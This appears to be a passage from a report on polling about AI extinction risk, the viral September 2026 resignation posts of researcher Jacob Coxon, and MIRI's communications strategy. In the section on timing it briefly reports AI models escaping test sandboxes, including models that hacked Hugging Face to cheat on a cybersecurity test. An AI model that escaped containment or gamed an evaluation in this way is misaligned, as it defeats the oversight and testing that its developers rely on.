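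Seismic also looked for people who would be easy to mobilise. Participants placed themselves between fifteen pairs of opposing statements, and the researchers used a clustering method to sort them into twenty groups with similar answers. In Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), it announced that five of these groups were close to civic action. It considers two of them especially promising:

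- "Tech-Positive Urbanites" are well-educated people who use AI a lot and join protests much more often than average. They worry mostly about their own jobs, and are twice as likely as other people to think that AI could soon do almost everything they do at work.
- "World Guardians" are somewhat older, more affluent and socially progressive. They vote and sign petitions, and worry more about future generations than about their own jobs. Six in ten think there is too little regulation of AI.

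Seismic estimates that there are 20 million Tech-Positive Urbanites and 31 million World Guardians in the five countries, or roughly 4% and 7% of adults. These descriptions are useful to an organisation deciding where to advertise. The description of Tech-Positive Urbanites also fits YouGov's finding that Americans who often use AI tools are more likely to be concerned about extinction.

But the survey can't show that either group would respond to a warning. Seismic chose the five groups because their members were worried about AI and inclined to take civic action, so those traits are not findings. People who already sign petitions might sign one about AI without any campaign, while a less active group might have more room to change. Seismic also formed the groups by pooling all five countries with equal weight. This makes sense for finding an international audience, but it is little help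 in judging whether Poles, say, are easier to mobilise than Germans.

### Fear of extinction outside the United States

Politico's September 2026 poll allows a direct comparison between the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. In each country, 55% to 65% of people saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to Vesti.az's Russian-language report *Большинство жителей шести стран увидели в ИИ угрозу человечеству*. Between 22% and 33% thought the risk was very low or non-existent.

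The American figure of 63%, which The Express Tribune reported, is near the top of a narrow range. Americans stand out more for how many thought destruction almost certain. The share was 17% in the US and averaged 12% across the six countries, which implies an average of about 11% in the other five.

AI safety organisations have campaigned far more in the United States and Britain than in France or Spain, yet levels of worry differ little between the countries. This suggests that their campaigning accounts for little of the worry. They could still have contributed indirectly, because Altman, Musk and Amodei repeated the warning that month and newspapers everywhere covered it.

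Other national polls used their own questions, and the answers vary with the wording, as they do in the United States. In December 2025, YouGov found that 75% of people in Britain were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity. When Quinnipiac asked Americans a similarly cautious question, 73% were concerned, so Britons and Americans probably feel much the same about a distant threat.

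Canada and Australia have polls from more than one date, so we can look for change. In Research Co.'s *Half of Canadians Perceive Artificial Intelligence as a Threat* (2025), 50% of Canadians called AI a threat to humanity, up four points in two years. Despite prominent warnings over the same period, the share who wanted to slow AI development fell six points to 49%. If each survey had about 1,000 respondents, the four-point rise could be chance. ControlAI had hardly begun its Canadian briefings by then, so these results are little evidence of the briefings' effect.

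Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) describes a January 2026 survey of 2,010 adults that measured awareness of AI risks separately from concern about them. Asked in an open question what AI's biggest risk was likely to be, only 10% gave an answer about losing control of AI, while 22% said job losses. When asked about the risk that AI would become conscious and escape human control, 68% were concerned, which ranked it sixteenth out of seventeen risks, below students cheating and harm to musicians' and artists' work.

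Both figures for loss of control were slightly lower than in the campaign's August 2025 survey, but Australians' support for strict rules that limit risk even if they slow innovation rose from 28% to 36%, too large a change to be chance. A campaign for regulation commissioned the survey, and the wording may have encouraged agreement, but the campaign had no obvious reason to want a low figure for loss of control.

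Britons also worry mostly about things other than existential risk. Seven in ten worry about AI's economic effects, and nearly six in ten agree with Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, according to King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026). In YouGov's open-ended interviews, 32% of UK residents raised misuse such as fraud and deepfakes. These findings fit Social Change Lab's British trial, where messages about jobs did much better than messages about extinction, as they had in Seismic's American message test.

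### Asia, Africa and Latin America

Large surveys outside rich Western countries mostly cover attitudes to AI in general, so they don't measure how many people fear extinction. They suggest, however, that unease is common in places where AI safety organisations have done little. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *Concern and excitement about AI*, found that roughly half of Brazilians were more concerned than excited, about as many as in the United States. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited than concerned.

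India shows how much these results depend on the question. In the Pew survey, only 19% of Indians were more concerned than excited, which suggests that India is one of the least worried countries in the world. But GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026), which covers Generation Z in 33 countries, reports that 40% of young Indians called the dangers of AI "very serious". That share, matched by young Americans, was the highest in any country surveyed.

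Age may explain part of this, but a more important reason is that people can be excited about AI and also think it dangerous. Across the 30 countries in Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, an average of 52% of people were excited about products that use AI and 53% said AI made them nervous, so at least some people felt both. Pew asked people to weigh the two feelings against each other, while GlobeScan asked only about the dangers.

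Many of these answers may not be firm opinions. Pew Research Center found that only 14% of Indians and 12% of Kenyans had heard a lot about AI, yet 34% of young Kenyans told GlobeScan that its dangers were very serious. The young people in GlobeScan's survey may know more than the average Kenyan, but some of them were probably reacting to the word "dangers". People with no settled view may be easier for AI safety organisations to persuade, but AI companies may find them just as easy to persuade.

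In GlobeScan's other figures, South Africa (39%) was close to the United States, while Mexico (33%), Argentina (30%) and Colombia (29%) were somewhat lower. Young people in China were far less likely to call the dangers very serious. They may sincerely believe AI is safe, or they may be reluctant to criticise a technology their government promotes. A warning might well change what reluctant people say in public less than what they think in private, and a survey would struggle to detect the difference.

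### Why countries differ

Trust in government is a natural explanation, since people may worry less about a technology if they expect officials to control it. In *Public Opinion*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country covered. The average is 54%, and the highest shares are in Singapore (81%) and Indonesia (76%). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which draws on surveys by Ipsos, Pew, and the University of Melbourne with KPMG, describes Southeast Asians as the most trusting and the most optimistic about AI.

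The GlobeScan figures fit this less well. Young Indonesians were almost as likely as young Americans to call AI's dangers very serious, and young Singaporeans were exactly as likely as young Britons. Trust seems to go with high hopes for AI rather than with a belief that its dangers are minor.

Trust could also affect what people do after a warning. Someone who is convinced of the danger may still not support a ban on superintelligence if they think their government would handle it badly. Warnings could therefore alarm Americans easily without persuading many of them to support a ban. Singaporeans might readily support a ban that their government proposed, but see no need to campaign for one. Nobody seems to have tested either possibility.

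There is better evidence that economic hopes matter. Ipsos found that excitement about AI tends to be highest in countries where people are optimistic about the economy. The same pattern appears within countries. Among Canadians in the highest income bracket, 46% told Research Co. that AI was an opportunity for humanity, compared with 29% in the lowest. Rich and poor Canadians have the same government and see much of the same news, so government and news can't easily explain the gap. Seismic also found that women and people on lower incomes were more worried than others in the five countries it surveyed.

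Sweden is a partial exception. A survey there by the think tank Futurion (2026) and Seismic found Swedes more negative about AI than people in the five countries had been a year earlier, and more likely to expect it to worsen unemployment. Trippenbach and colleagues had suggested that Europeans are calmer about AI at work partly because they have stronger job protection. Sweden has strong protection too, so this can't be the whole explanation. But opinion became more negative in several countries between the two surveys, so Swedes might have looked less unusual if Seismic had surveyed everyone in the same month.

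Language and press coverage are harder to assess. Most warnings about extinction first appear in English, and YouGov's *English-speaking western countries more negative about AI than western Europeans* found that people in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States were more negative than those in five European countries. That difference is consistent with the warnings having worked, but people were typically most negative about AI's impact on jobs, the news media and older people, which the warnings are not about. The surveys also conflict on Italy. It was one of YouGov's five more positive countries, which would fit an explanation based on language, but Pew had found Italians as concerned as Americans, which would not.

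Poushter and colleagues found that in many countries, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to be mainly excited about it. Among South Koreans, 39% of those who had heard a lot were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. Enthusiasts probably read more about AI, so this doesn't show that reading about it makes people enthusiastic. But an organisation can't assume that more coverage of AI in general will make people more worried.

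Local messengers might matter more than the amount of coverage. The Existential Risk Observatory began in Amsterdam partly on the theory that the Dutch public needed to hear about extinction risk in its own media. It aimed to place at least three articles a year in leading Dutch outlets and as many in American ones (Existential Risk Observatory, 2022). Its follow-up experiment, *AI X-risk in the News*, tested seven media items on 350 Americans in April 2023. About half of the people who saw items from The Economist, CNBC, CNN or an article by Yudkowsky in Time became more aware of the risk, compared with about 30% for two items from Fox News. More than 80% had at least some trust in the first four outlets, and fewer than 60% trusted Fox.

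The Observatory concludes that warnings from trusted outlets work better. That is plausible, but the items also differed in content and length, and the Fox video raised people's estimates of the risk about as much as the Economist article did. The sample probably leaned liberal too. A more conservative group might have trusted Fox more and The Economist less, so the ranking may not hold for other Americans. The Observatory also cautions that the results may not apply to people with other languages and cultures.

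The earlier experiment also gives reason to doubt that a famous name is enough. The CNN video did especially well, which one reader of *Paper Summary* attributed to Hawking's reputation. Another reader pointed out that the CNBC article was also mostly about Hawking but had an unremarkable effect, while most of the video was an interview with the documentary maker James Barrat, who spoke very well. If Barrat's speaking explains the video's effect, the lesson for other countries is to find a good speaker in the local language before looking for a celebrity.

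Translation can change what people appear to want. A Politico poll offered Americans a choice that English-language coverage called a pause and Vesti.az, writing in Russian, called slowing AI down. The difference matters because many more Americans want a slowdown than a stop. The Russian wording came from a journalist rather than the questionnaire, but pollsters face the same difficulty with every translated question.

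People in different countries also answer surveys differently. In many countries in the Pew survey, older people were more likely to be concerned about AI but less likely to answer, so the published figures for concern in those countries are probably too low. People in some cultures also tend to choose the middle of a scale, and "equally concerned and excited" was the most popular answer in 15 of Pew's 25 countries. Small differences in rank are therefore weak evidence that one country is more concerned than another. The gap between Americans and South Koreans is too large to dismiss, though part of it may reflect how people answer surveys.

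### Where evidence is missing

All eight organisations described at the start are based in North America or Europe. PauseAI's volunteers are the most widely spread. Even ControlAI's $50 million plan covers only the G7, which includes Japan but not China, India or any country in Africa or Latin America. A ban on superintelligence would have to bind China, but the organisations have published almost nothing on how Chinese citizens or officials respond to their argument. Chinese citizens can't vote out a government that ignores them, so evidence about officials and scientists would probably be more useful there than another opinion poll.

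The organisations could find out fairly cheaply whether the same warning works better in some countries than in others by running the same randomised trial in each, with a carefully translated warning. Climate researchers have run a similar trial in 63 countries. If people's estimates of the risk vary as much as in the calculation for a follow-up trial above, detecting that a warning shifts those estimates four points more in one country than in another would take about 3,100 people across the two countries, or about $25,000 at the price Social Change Lab budgeted. Detecting a two-point difference would take four times as many people. The trial could also test whether local messengers help if half of the people who received the warning heard it from a local speaker and half from an American, though this would need a larger sample.

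Such a trial would be easiest in the United States and western Europe, where companies can quickly supply large online samples. In India and Kenya, where most people have heard little about AI, researchers would need to interview many participants by telephone or in person.

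## Public attention to open letters, resignations and videos

Polls seldom show which warnings people have come across. View counts and search records provide some of this information. They show that one warning in September 2026 spread much further than similar earlier ones, although no organisation issued it and it contained little that was new.

On the evening of 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent about three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. In seven posts he accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives". The announcement had more than 90 million views in under 24 hours, according to a TIME interview reproduced in The Bhutanese's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*.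 It had over 150 million by 10 September, when Forlini (2026) wrote about it for Fortune, and 169 million by 13 September, according to paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*.

### Nine warnings since 2023

People with similar standing, or more, had been giving similar warnings for over three years.

| Date | Warning | Who gave it | Views on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Open letter asking for a six-month pause | Future of Life Institute, with AI researchers and executives | – |
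| May 2023 | Departure from Google, to speak freely about the risk | Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field | – |
| May 2023 | One-sentence statement on extinction | Center for AI Safety, with heads of AI companies | – |
| May 2024 | Resignation from OpenAI | Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team | 6.1 million |
| October 2025 | Statement asking for a prohibition on superintelligence | Future of Life Institute | – |
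| February 2026 | Resignation from Anthropic | Mrinank Sharma, of its safeguards team | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| February 2026 | Essay on the disruption AI will cause | Matt Shumer, who is involved in an AI start-up | 76.5 million |
| July 2026 | Open letter on pacing AI development | More than 1,100 employees of AI companies | – |
| September 2026 | Resignation from Anthropic | Jacob Coxon | 169 million in five days |

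The figures for Leike and Sharma come from *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), and the figure for Shumer comes from SFist (2026). A dash marks a warning that spread mainly through news reports and websites, which have no shared count of views. We therefore can't say how many times more people saw Coxon's posts than saw the 2023 letter, which newspapers around the world covered.

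The posts on X are easier to compare. Coxon's view total is 28 times Leike's. After a similar length of time, Coxon had about 150 times as many views as Sharma, who had left the same company seven months earlier, warning that "the world is in peril".

One person can view a post several times, but journalists often count each view as a separate person. PBS reported that Coxon's posts "reached more than 100 million people overnight". If the average viewer saw them three times, 169 million views would come from about 56 million people, spread over many countries.

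### What people searched for

Searching takes a little effort, so searches show interest better than views do. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety's statement and the international AI safety summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides by people who had confided in chatbots. The researchers conclude that the public responds to stories about harm that has already happened, and not to warnings about extinction.

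The search data are reasonable evidence that the 2023 warnings didn't lead many people to read about extinction, but weaker evidence that people ignored the warnings. Search services such as Google Trends usually publish an index in which the busiest moment scores 100, so one large peak can make everything before it look close to zero. The choice of phrase also matters. Someone who had just heard Hinton on the news would be more likely to search for his name, or for "will AI kill us", than for "AI extinction".

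The series ends in 2025, and nobody seems to have published the same searches for September 2026, so there are only rough substitutes. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* reports that Wikipedia had an article about Coxon the day after he resigned, which shows that the press had covered him heavily. The Existential Risk Observatory's awareness figure also rose in 2026, but that summer's AI incidents alone could explain the rise.

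### Why Coxon's posts spread further

Journalists and bloggers offered several explanations within days. Each can be checked, at least roughly, against the warnings that spread less.

Being an insider may have helped Coxon, since people may trust insiders more than campaigners, but Leike, Sharma and Hinton were insiders too, and Hinton and Leike were far more senior. Shumer's essay shows that a post about AI can get tens of millions of views without an insider's authority. He didn't work at any of the leading companies, and he had used AI to help edit the essay. Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?* reported 33 million views at a time when sceptics were calling it "AI-generated word salad", and the count later more than doubled. The essay was mostly about lost jobs, though, so it doesn't show that an outsider could have spread a warning about extinction as widely.

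Two details made Coxon a more convincing insider than most. He had built the technology rather than worked on its safety, and he left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any of his shares. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the lost shares on 9 September and noted that earlier safety resigners had presumably kept theirs. Losing the shares helps counter the common suspicion that warnings from AI companies are marketing, though he still owned equity in OpenAI. His posts already had 115 million views when Axios published the story, so news of the lost shares can't have caused those views, though it may have earned him more sympathetic interviews.

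The company Coxon criticised may also have mattered. Fortune (2026) observes that most earlier public criticism of this kind was aimed at OpenAI, while Anthropic had long presented itself as the company most concerned with safety. Leike moved to Anthropic in the same month that he left OpenAI, so readers in 2024 could conclude that one company was careless and another was better. Coxon told them that neither was acting responsibly. Sharma's departure weakens this explanation, because Sharma had also left Anthropic and hardly anyone outside the industry noticed.

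### Colleagues who agreed

Unusually, Coxon's colleagues agreed with him in public while still working for the company. On the same night, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within a decade and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligence under control. Two other safety researchers there, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". By 13 September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, as paddo reports, and had published a plan to keep building AI.

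In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport wrote that former employees had made such claims before and that these replies were more shocking than the resignation. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) similarly says that Hubinger's support made the warning "vastly more explosive". It compares the statement to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

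Of the explanations that depend on the message itself, the replies from colleagues have the most support. They came early enough to matter, and Lichtenberg lists them first among the differences from previous episodes. A single resigner may have a grudge or be mistaken about what his colleagues think, but it is much harder to dismiss him on those grounds when the colleagues confirm what he says. Still, people mostly saw Hubinger's reply because Coxon's posts were already spreading, and there is no record of how many views the reply added.

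More than 1,100 employees signed the letter of July 2026, including co-founders of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist. This was far more confirmation than three researchers on X had provided, but the letter attracted much less attention. The most likely reason is that it urged the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. A reader could approve of that request without learning that some signatories fear that everyone will die, a fear that was unmistakable in Hubinger's sentence.

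This fits Soares's advice to speak plainly better than it fits the Seismic Foundation's view that extinction is a poor theme for engaging the public. It isn't decisive, because the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement was just as plain about extinction, and heads of AI companies signed it. Seismic was also concerned mainly with getting people to act, so views from people who then do nothing don't weaken its argument.

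### Incidents and data centres

Coxon told WIRED that the spread of his posts was "basically a question of timing", according to Gizmodo. He pointed to recent cases in which AI models had escaped from sandboxes, the closed environments where companies test them. In the best-known case, OpenAI's models escaped and hacked Hugging Face to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, also credits timing. He argues that people had tried for years to raise the alarm without it catching on, and that the events of 2026 made the public more receptive. He mentions the Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about how fluids move.

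An incident gives people a reason to take a warning seriously that no argument can. The success of Engagious's script about the Hugging Face incident fits this. But a recent incident does not seem to be enough by itself, since the July letter came after the escape, and partly because of it, yet did not spread as well. Perhaps the public needed several incidents, or time for the details to come out, but these are only guesses.

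Lichtenberg puts more weight on opposition to data centres, which weren't a political issue when Hinton left Google. Three trackers found that American opinion shifted from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth roughly $130 billion, in the first quarter of that year. By September, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey did not think building data centres rapidly was good, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. On this account, Coxon was addressing people who were already angry with AI companies and ready to believe the worst of them.

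That is plausible, and it fits the polls in which Americans became more negative about AI in general. But nobody has asked the people who shared Coxon's posts what they thought about data centres. Someone who objects to a higher electricity bill has no particular reason to believe in superintelligence, and might think talk of it is hype.

Two warnings from February 2026 offer a better test of both explanations. Sharma and Shumer published within days of each other, to the same public, with the same incidents in the news and the same mood about data centres. Sharma's warning got about a million views in two days, while Shumer's had 76.5 million by 12 February. These shared conditions may limit how far a warning can spread, but they don't explain why Shumer's spread so much further than Sharma's.

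It is also hard to explain after the event why one warning succeeded. Dozens of people have issued warnings about AI since 2023, and commentators searched the most successful one for features that the others lacked, but any post has many such features. Only one warning has succeeded on this scale, and at least four conditions were present at once, so no comparison can show which of them was necessary.

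### How a cascade works

A cascade could explain the size of the difference without needing any large cause. Suppose that X first shows a post to 50,000 people, and that every 100 people who see it share it enough to bring in another 90. Those 90 bring in 81, who bring in about 73, and so on. The total is

50,000 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 500,000 views.

If every 100 viewers bring in 99 others, the total is 5 million. If they bring in 99.9, it is 50 million. The largest total is a hundred times the smallest, though the rate of sharing is only 11% higher. In real networks, people run out of friends who haven't seen the post, and the platform's software decides what to promote, but small differences in sharing still have large effects when every 100 viewers bring in nearly 100 others. Coxon's message may therefore have been only slightly more shareable than Sharma's, perhaps because of Hubinger's reply,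 the incidents or the mood about data centres, rather than 150 times as interesting.

Lichtenberg also describes what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, which affects belief as well as reach. A claim seems more plausible the more often people come across it, so some of them repeat it, and others then come across it more often. This can continue without new evidence. People may also start repeating the claim because everyone they respect seems to accept it, which makes agreement look wider than it is.

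Economists have a stricter version, the information cascade, in which a crowd can go wrong even though everyone behaves sensibly. In a simple example, people decide one after another whether a warning is true. Each has a private hunch that is right 60% of the time, and can see what earlier people decided but not their hunches. The first two people have hunches that the warning is true, and say so. The third has a hunch that it is false, but he can work out that the first two had the opposite hunch. Two hunches outweigh one, so he says "true" as well. Everyone after him is in the same position, so their own hunches no longer affect what they say.

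A cascade of this kind starts as soon as one answer is two ahead. The chance that it settles on the wrong answer is

0.4² ÷ (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.16 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 31%.

An onlooker who sees the crowd agree should therefore be about 69% confident that it is right, whether the crowd contains ten people or a hundred million, because all the evidence came from the first few. If everyone had instead written down their hunch in private, a thousand hunches would have made the onlooker almost certain.

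So the number of views isn't evidence for or against the claim that AI could cause extinction, because a cascade can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one. Leike's posts had one twenty-eighth as many views as Coxon's, but that didn't make them less likely to be correct.

The colleagues' replies differ because they came from people with relevant knowledge. Hubinger and Benton are good sources on what researchers at Anthropic believe, which was a large part of Coxon's claim, but they are weaker as independent sources on the danger itself. Lambert, who thinks the chance of complete extinction is too low to be worth discussing, argues that people at the leading companies work in an atmosphere that distorts their forecasts. If he is right, agreement among three researchers from one company is closer to one opinion than to three independent ones. However, Hinton had reached a similar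 view at Google, and gave odds of 10% to 20%.

One weakness of cascades as an explanation is that they fit almost any outcome. They would also have explained Coxon's posts stopping at a million views. The theory does predict that people can't tell beforehand which warning will take off, and this seems to be true. Lambert thinks that nobody, including Coxon, knew how far the posts would go.

### What part the organisations played

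Coxon did not work for any of the eight organisations described at the start, and none of them announced his resignation. They may still have contributed before, during and after it.

The clearest contribution from AI safety organisations was the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement from 2023. When a journalist accused Coxon of "doomer posting", he replied that anyone could look at the chief executives' public statements. TIME then reminded its readers that Sam Altman and Amodei had signed the 2023 statement. It had little visible effect on searches when it was published, but three years later it was useful for showing that Coxon had not invented the fear. Counting attention only in the weeks after a statement misses this kind of effect.

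Coxon may also have learned the argument from the movement. He told TIME that he was inspired by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, and wants to do similar work. *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) goes much further, describing Coxon as a long-standing believer who joined the companies with his mind made up. Goertzel, who is trying to build human-level AI himself, cites a 2021 fellowship at Newspeak House, a London college for people who want to change politics, and a 2022 scholarship of $20,159 from a foundation that funds effective altruism, though he concedes that the exact amount is "online gossip".

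A scholarship in 2022 is poor evidence that anyone planned a resignation in 2026. It would be better evidence that Coxon had heard the case for extinction risk before he joined OpenAI. If he had, the slow work of persuading technically able students eventually produced a more effective messenger than any of the organisations had. The route through people who work in AI took at least four years in this case.

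The organisations' part in the publicity is disputed. Coxon gave the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted. Lambert suspects that Coxon also told safety groups that morning and asked them to spread the news, which Lambert calls normal practice. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day, whether by coincidence or design. Lambert describes the publicity as "opportunistic media coordination", not a mass political campaign.

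The news site Pirate Wires made a more specific allegation. *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (SmokingJoe, 2026) reposted the site's summary, which says that DEY., a public relations firm with many prominent clients in AI safety, was booking Coxon's interviews. Coxon had said he was not working with any third party. One source told Pirate Wires that the firm had also booked Soares, MIRI's president, in advance for interviews that overlapped with the announcement. If these anonymous sources are right, Soares was ready to explain the argument on the day when public interest in it was highest, as a competent campaign would arrange.

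In the simple model of sharing, a post's final reach is proportional to the number of people who see it at the start. If friendly groups doubled Coxon's first audience from 50,000 to 100,000, they also doubled the total. That would be a very large number of extra views, but it can't account for the 150-fold difference between Coxon's reach and Sharma's unless the early burst also led X's software to promote the posts. Interviews came later, after most of the views. Publicity work probably had more effect on what newspapers and broadcasters said about the warning than on how far it spread on X.

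The weakest part was turning the attention into action. Forlini complained that Coxon failed to answer the most essential question, what people are supposed to do. Coxon did tell TIME that companies should at least agree not to use powerful internal models to speed up the development of the next ones, but that is a request to a few executives and gives alarmed members of the public nothing to sign, join or ask for.

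The organisations had been trying to fill this gap. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes how some safety groups have moved from advising governments to protests, hunger strikes and high-profile campaigns. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the movement warned the public before building a coalition broad enough to channel people's anxiety and anger into politics. September 2026 provided a test of that criticism. If one view in 10,000 had led somebody to join a mailing list, Coxon's posts would have brought in about 17,000 subscribers, nearly a tenth of the size of ControlAI's list when its leaders wrote their plan. Each organisation knows how many people joined it that week, and publishing the daily figures for August and September would show whether there was a rise on anything like this scale.

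On balance, the insiders seem to have caught the public's attention mostly by themselves, using arguments and old statements that the organisations had supplied. This may be unavoidable, because only the people building AI can confirm that they are afraid of it, as campaigners had been saying since 2023. According to Axios, people were alarmed to discover that leading researchers routinely discuss the odds of human extinction.

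### The price of a minute watched

An organisation can't plan to have a Coxon, but it can pay for videos. It may buy adverts, make its own films or pay online creators who already have an audience. The usual way to compare these is the cost of each minute that people watch:

cost per minute = total cost ÷ (views × average minutes watched).

If people watch a YouTube advert for 15 seconds on average, a thousand showings add up to 250 minutes of viewing. ControlAI's leaders assume that a thousand showings cost $9, which works out at 3.6 cents per minute. Across their price range, a minute costs between 1.2 and 9.2 cents.

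An estimate of what creators cost will nearly always be too low if it is based on a successful video, because most videos do not find a large audience and the estimate leaves out the money spent on those. Suppose, with invented figures, that an organisation pays a creator $12,000 for a ten-minute film about superintelligence. If 200,000 people watch it for four minutes each, the organisation pays 1.5 cents per minute watched, less than half the price of the advert. If it pays for ten such films, and one gets 200,000 views while the other nine get 20,000 each, the average is 7.9 cents a minute, more than twice the price of the advert.

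By the same measure, the 169 million views of Coxon's posts come to about 8.5 million minutes, if each view lasted three seconds. Eleven of the successful films would supply as much viewing time for about $130,000, but the same number of views would cost about $1.5 million at ControlAI's advertising price. These two estimates of what the attention was worth differ by a factor of nearly twelve, and both leave out the reason it mattered, which is that journalists and senators were among those who saw the posts.

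Watch time also doesn't show who was watching. Regular viewers of a channel about AI risk mostly agree with it already, and without this video they might well have watched another on the same subject. In that case, the organisation would have paid for minutes it would have had anyway. Watch time also includes people who are only half paying attention, such as those who play videos while they cook. A viewer who finishes a film convinced that robots will become evil, which is not the argument, counts for as much as one who understood it.

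Longer formats do have an advantage, because seven short posts can convey that researchers are afraid but have little room to explain why. A long podcast such as Kokotajlo's with Rogan comes much closer than a post to the hour of argument that moved the newcomers at Harvard. An organisation could test whether a film works as well by using one as the warning in the follow-up trial costed earlier. The film's cost per person whose mind it changed would be much higher than a few cents, but it would be a more useful figure.

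## The record of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

MIRI has warned about superintelligence for longer than any other organisation. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic at 27, he repeated an argument that MIRI had been making since he was a small child. Few organisations have written as frankly about their own plans and failures. But MIRI has made the general public a priority only since 2023, so most of its record concerns its efforts to persuade specialists.

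### From building AI to warning about it

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. They assumed that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. Yudkowsky then decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment, the problem of giving such a machine aims that people could accept.

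From about 2006 to 2012, MIRI mainly built communities of people interested in existential risk and in reasoning well. In 2013 it moved on to "agent foundations", theoretical research on how an ideal reasoner would form beliefs and make decisions. It started a more practical engineering programme in 2017. At the end of 2020, Soares wrote that this programme had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan.

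Yudkowsky drew a public reaction in early 2023 with an interview on the podcast Bankless and an article in TIME that called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reports that the article was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week and prompted worried questions at a White House press briefing. Later in 2023, MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, attended a Senate forum on AI, which Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened by asking everyone for their p(doom).

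MIRI concluded that persuading governments was very unlikely to work, but more likely to work than anything else it could think of. In 2024 it announced that it would probably now put policy and communication before research. Lisa Thiergart, a colleague at MIRI, disagreed in a footnote, arguing that research was MIRI's real strength. Thiergart expected technical evidence aimed at government advisers and AI companies to achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

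The reaction that encouraged MIRI came in the months after ChatGPT's launch, when people were unusually curious about AI. YouGov's polls suggest that concern about extinction was then close to a peak, since it fell over the next year and a half. MIRI may therefore have changed course partly in response to a temporary mood.

### The 2024 communications strategy

In May 2024 MIRI published a plan to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. As a less dramatic first step, MIRI asks governments and companies to build an "off-switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to halt development if they later decide to.

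MIRI's main audience is policymakers and their staff. It also wants to reach their advisers, especially those with experience in national security, and it wants to reach the general public because elected officials want to please their constituents. It doesn't expect to convince a large majority of recognised AI experts. This is realistic, given how little Field's readings changed the views of people who work in machine learning, but it could make policymakers harder to convince. MIRI admits that some policymakers can't judge its claims for themselves, and many of them will ask those same experts.

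Several people had advised MIRI to be more diplomatic and save its credibility for when it mattered. It refused, partly because other groups already take that approach and partly because it thinks audiences notice when someone is managing them. MIRI says it wants to "shatter" the Overton window (the range of ideas people treat as respectable) rather than shift it, and accepts that some people may stop inviting its staff.

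MIRI is blunt mainly because it has little use for a compromise. If any developer anywhere can cause extinction, a law that slightly slows developers in one country achieves almost nothing. MIRI would therefore see little success in winning such a law with a softer message, though most campaigns would consider that a success.

MIRI had tried opinion articles, podcasts and interviews, and planned a new website, a short book and a detailed online reference. It distinguished lasting "rock" content, such as a book, from "wave" content that responds to the news. Someone might hear a MIRI spokesperson on a talk show, read the book, and then subscribe to a newsletter that keeps reminding them of the subject.

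MIRI admits that the effect of these channels is hard to measure, and says this is why it uses so many. Using many channels is a sensible way to find an audience, but it makes measurement even harder, because the same person may hear a podcast and read an article in the same week. Asking each new subscriber where they first heard the argument would take almost no effort and at least show which channels bring people in.

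### What readers objected to

The first long reply to the strategy came from a reader who put the chance of extinction from AI this century below 20%. The reader complained that MIRI relies on analogies and rarely predicts anything that should happen before the catastrophe, so nobody can check its theory in time.

Yudkowsky answers this complaint by saying that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. A defender pointed out that scientists can project the climate in 2100 without knowing the weather two months from now. Another reader replied that those scientists also make projections for 2040 and 2070, and that an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear on the way. By this reasoning, MIRI should be able to predict something about the next few years, even if it can't predict everything. One critic added that Yudkowsky had expected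 a small group to program a self-improving AI, and had dismissed the neural networks that today's systems use.

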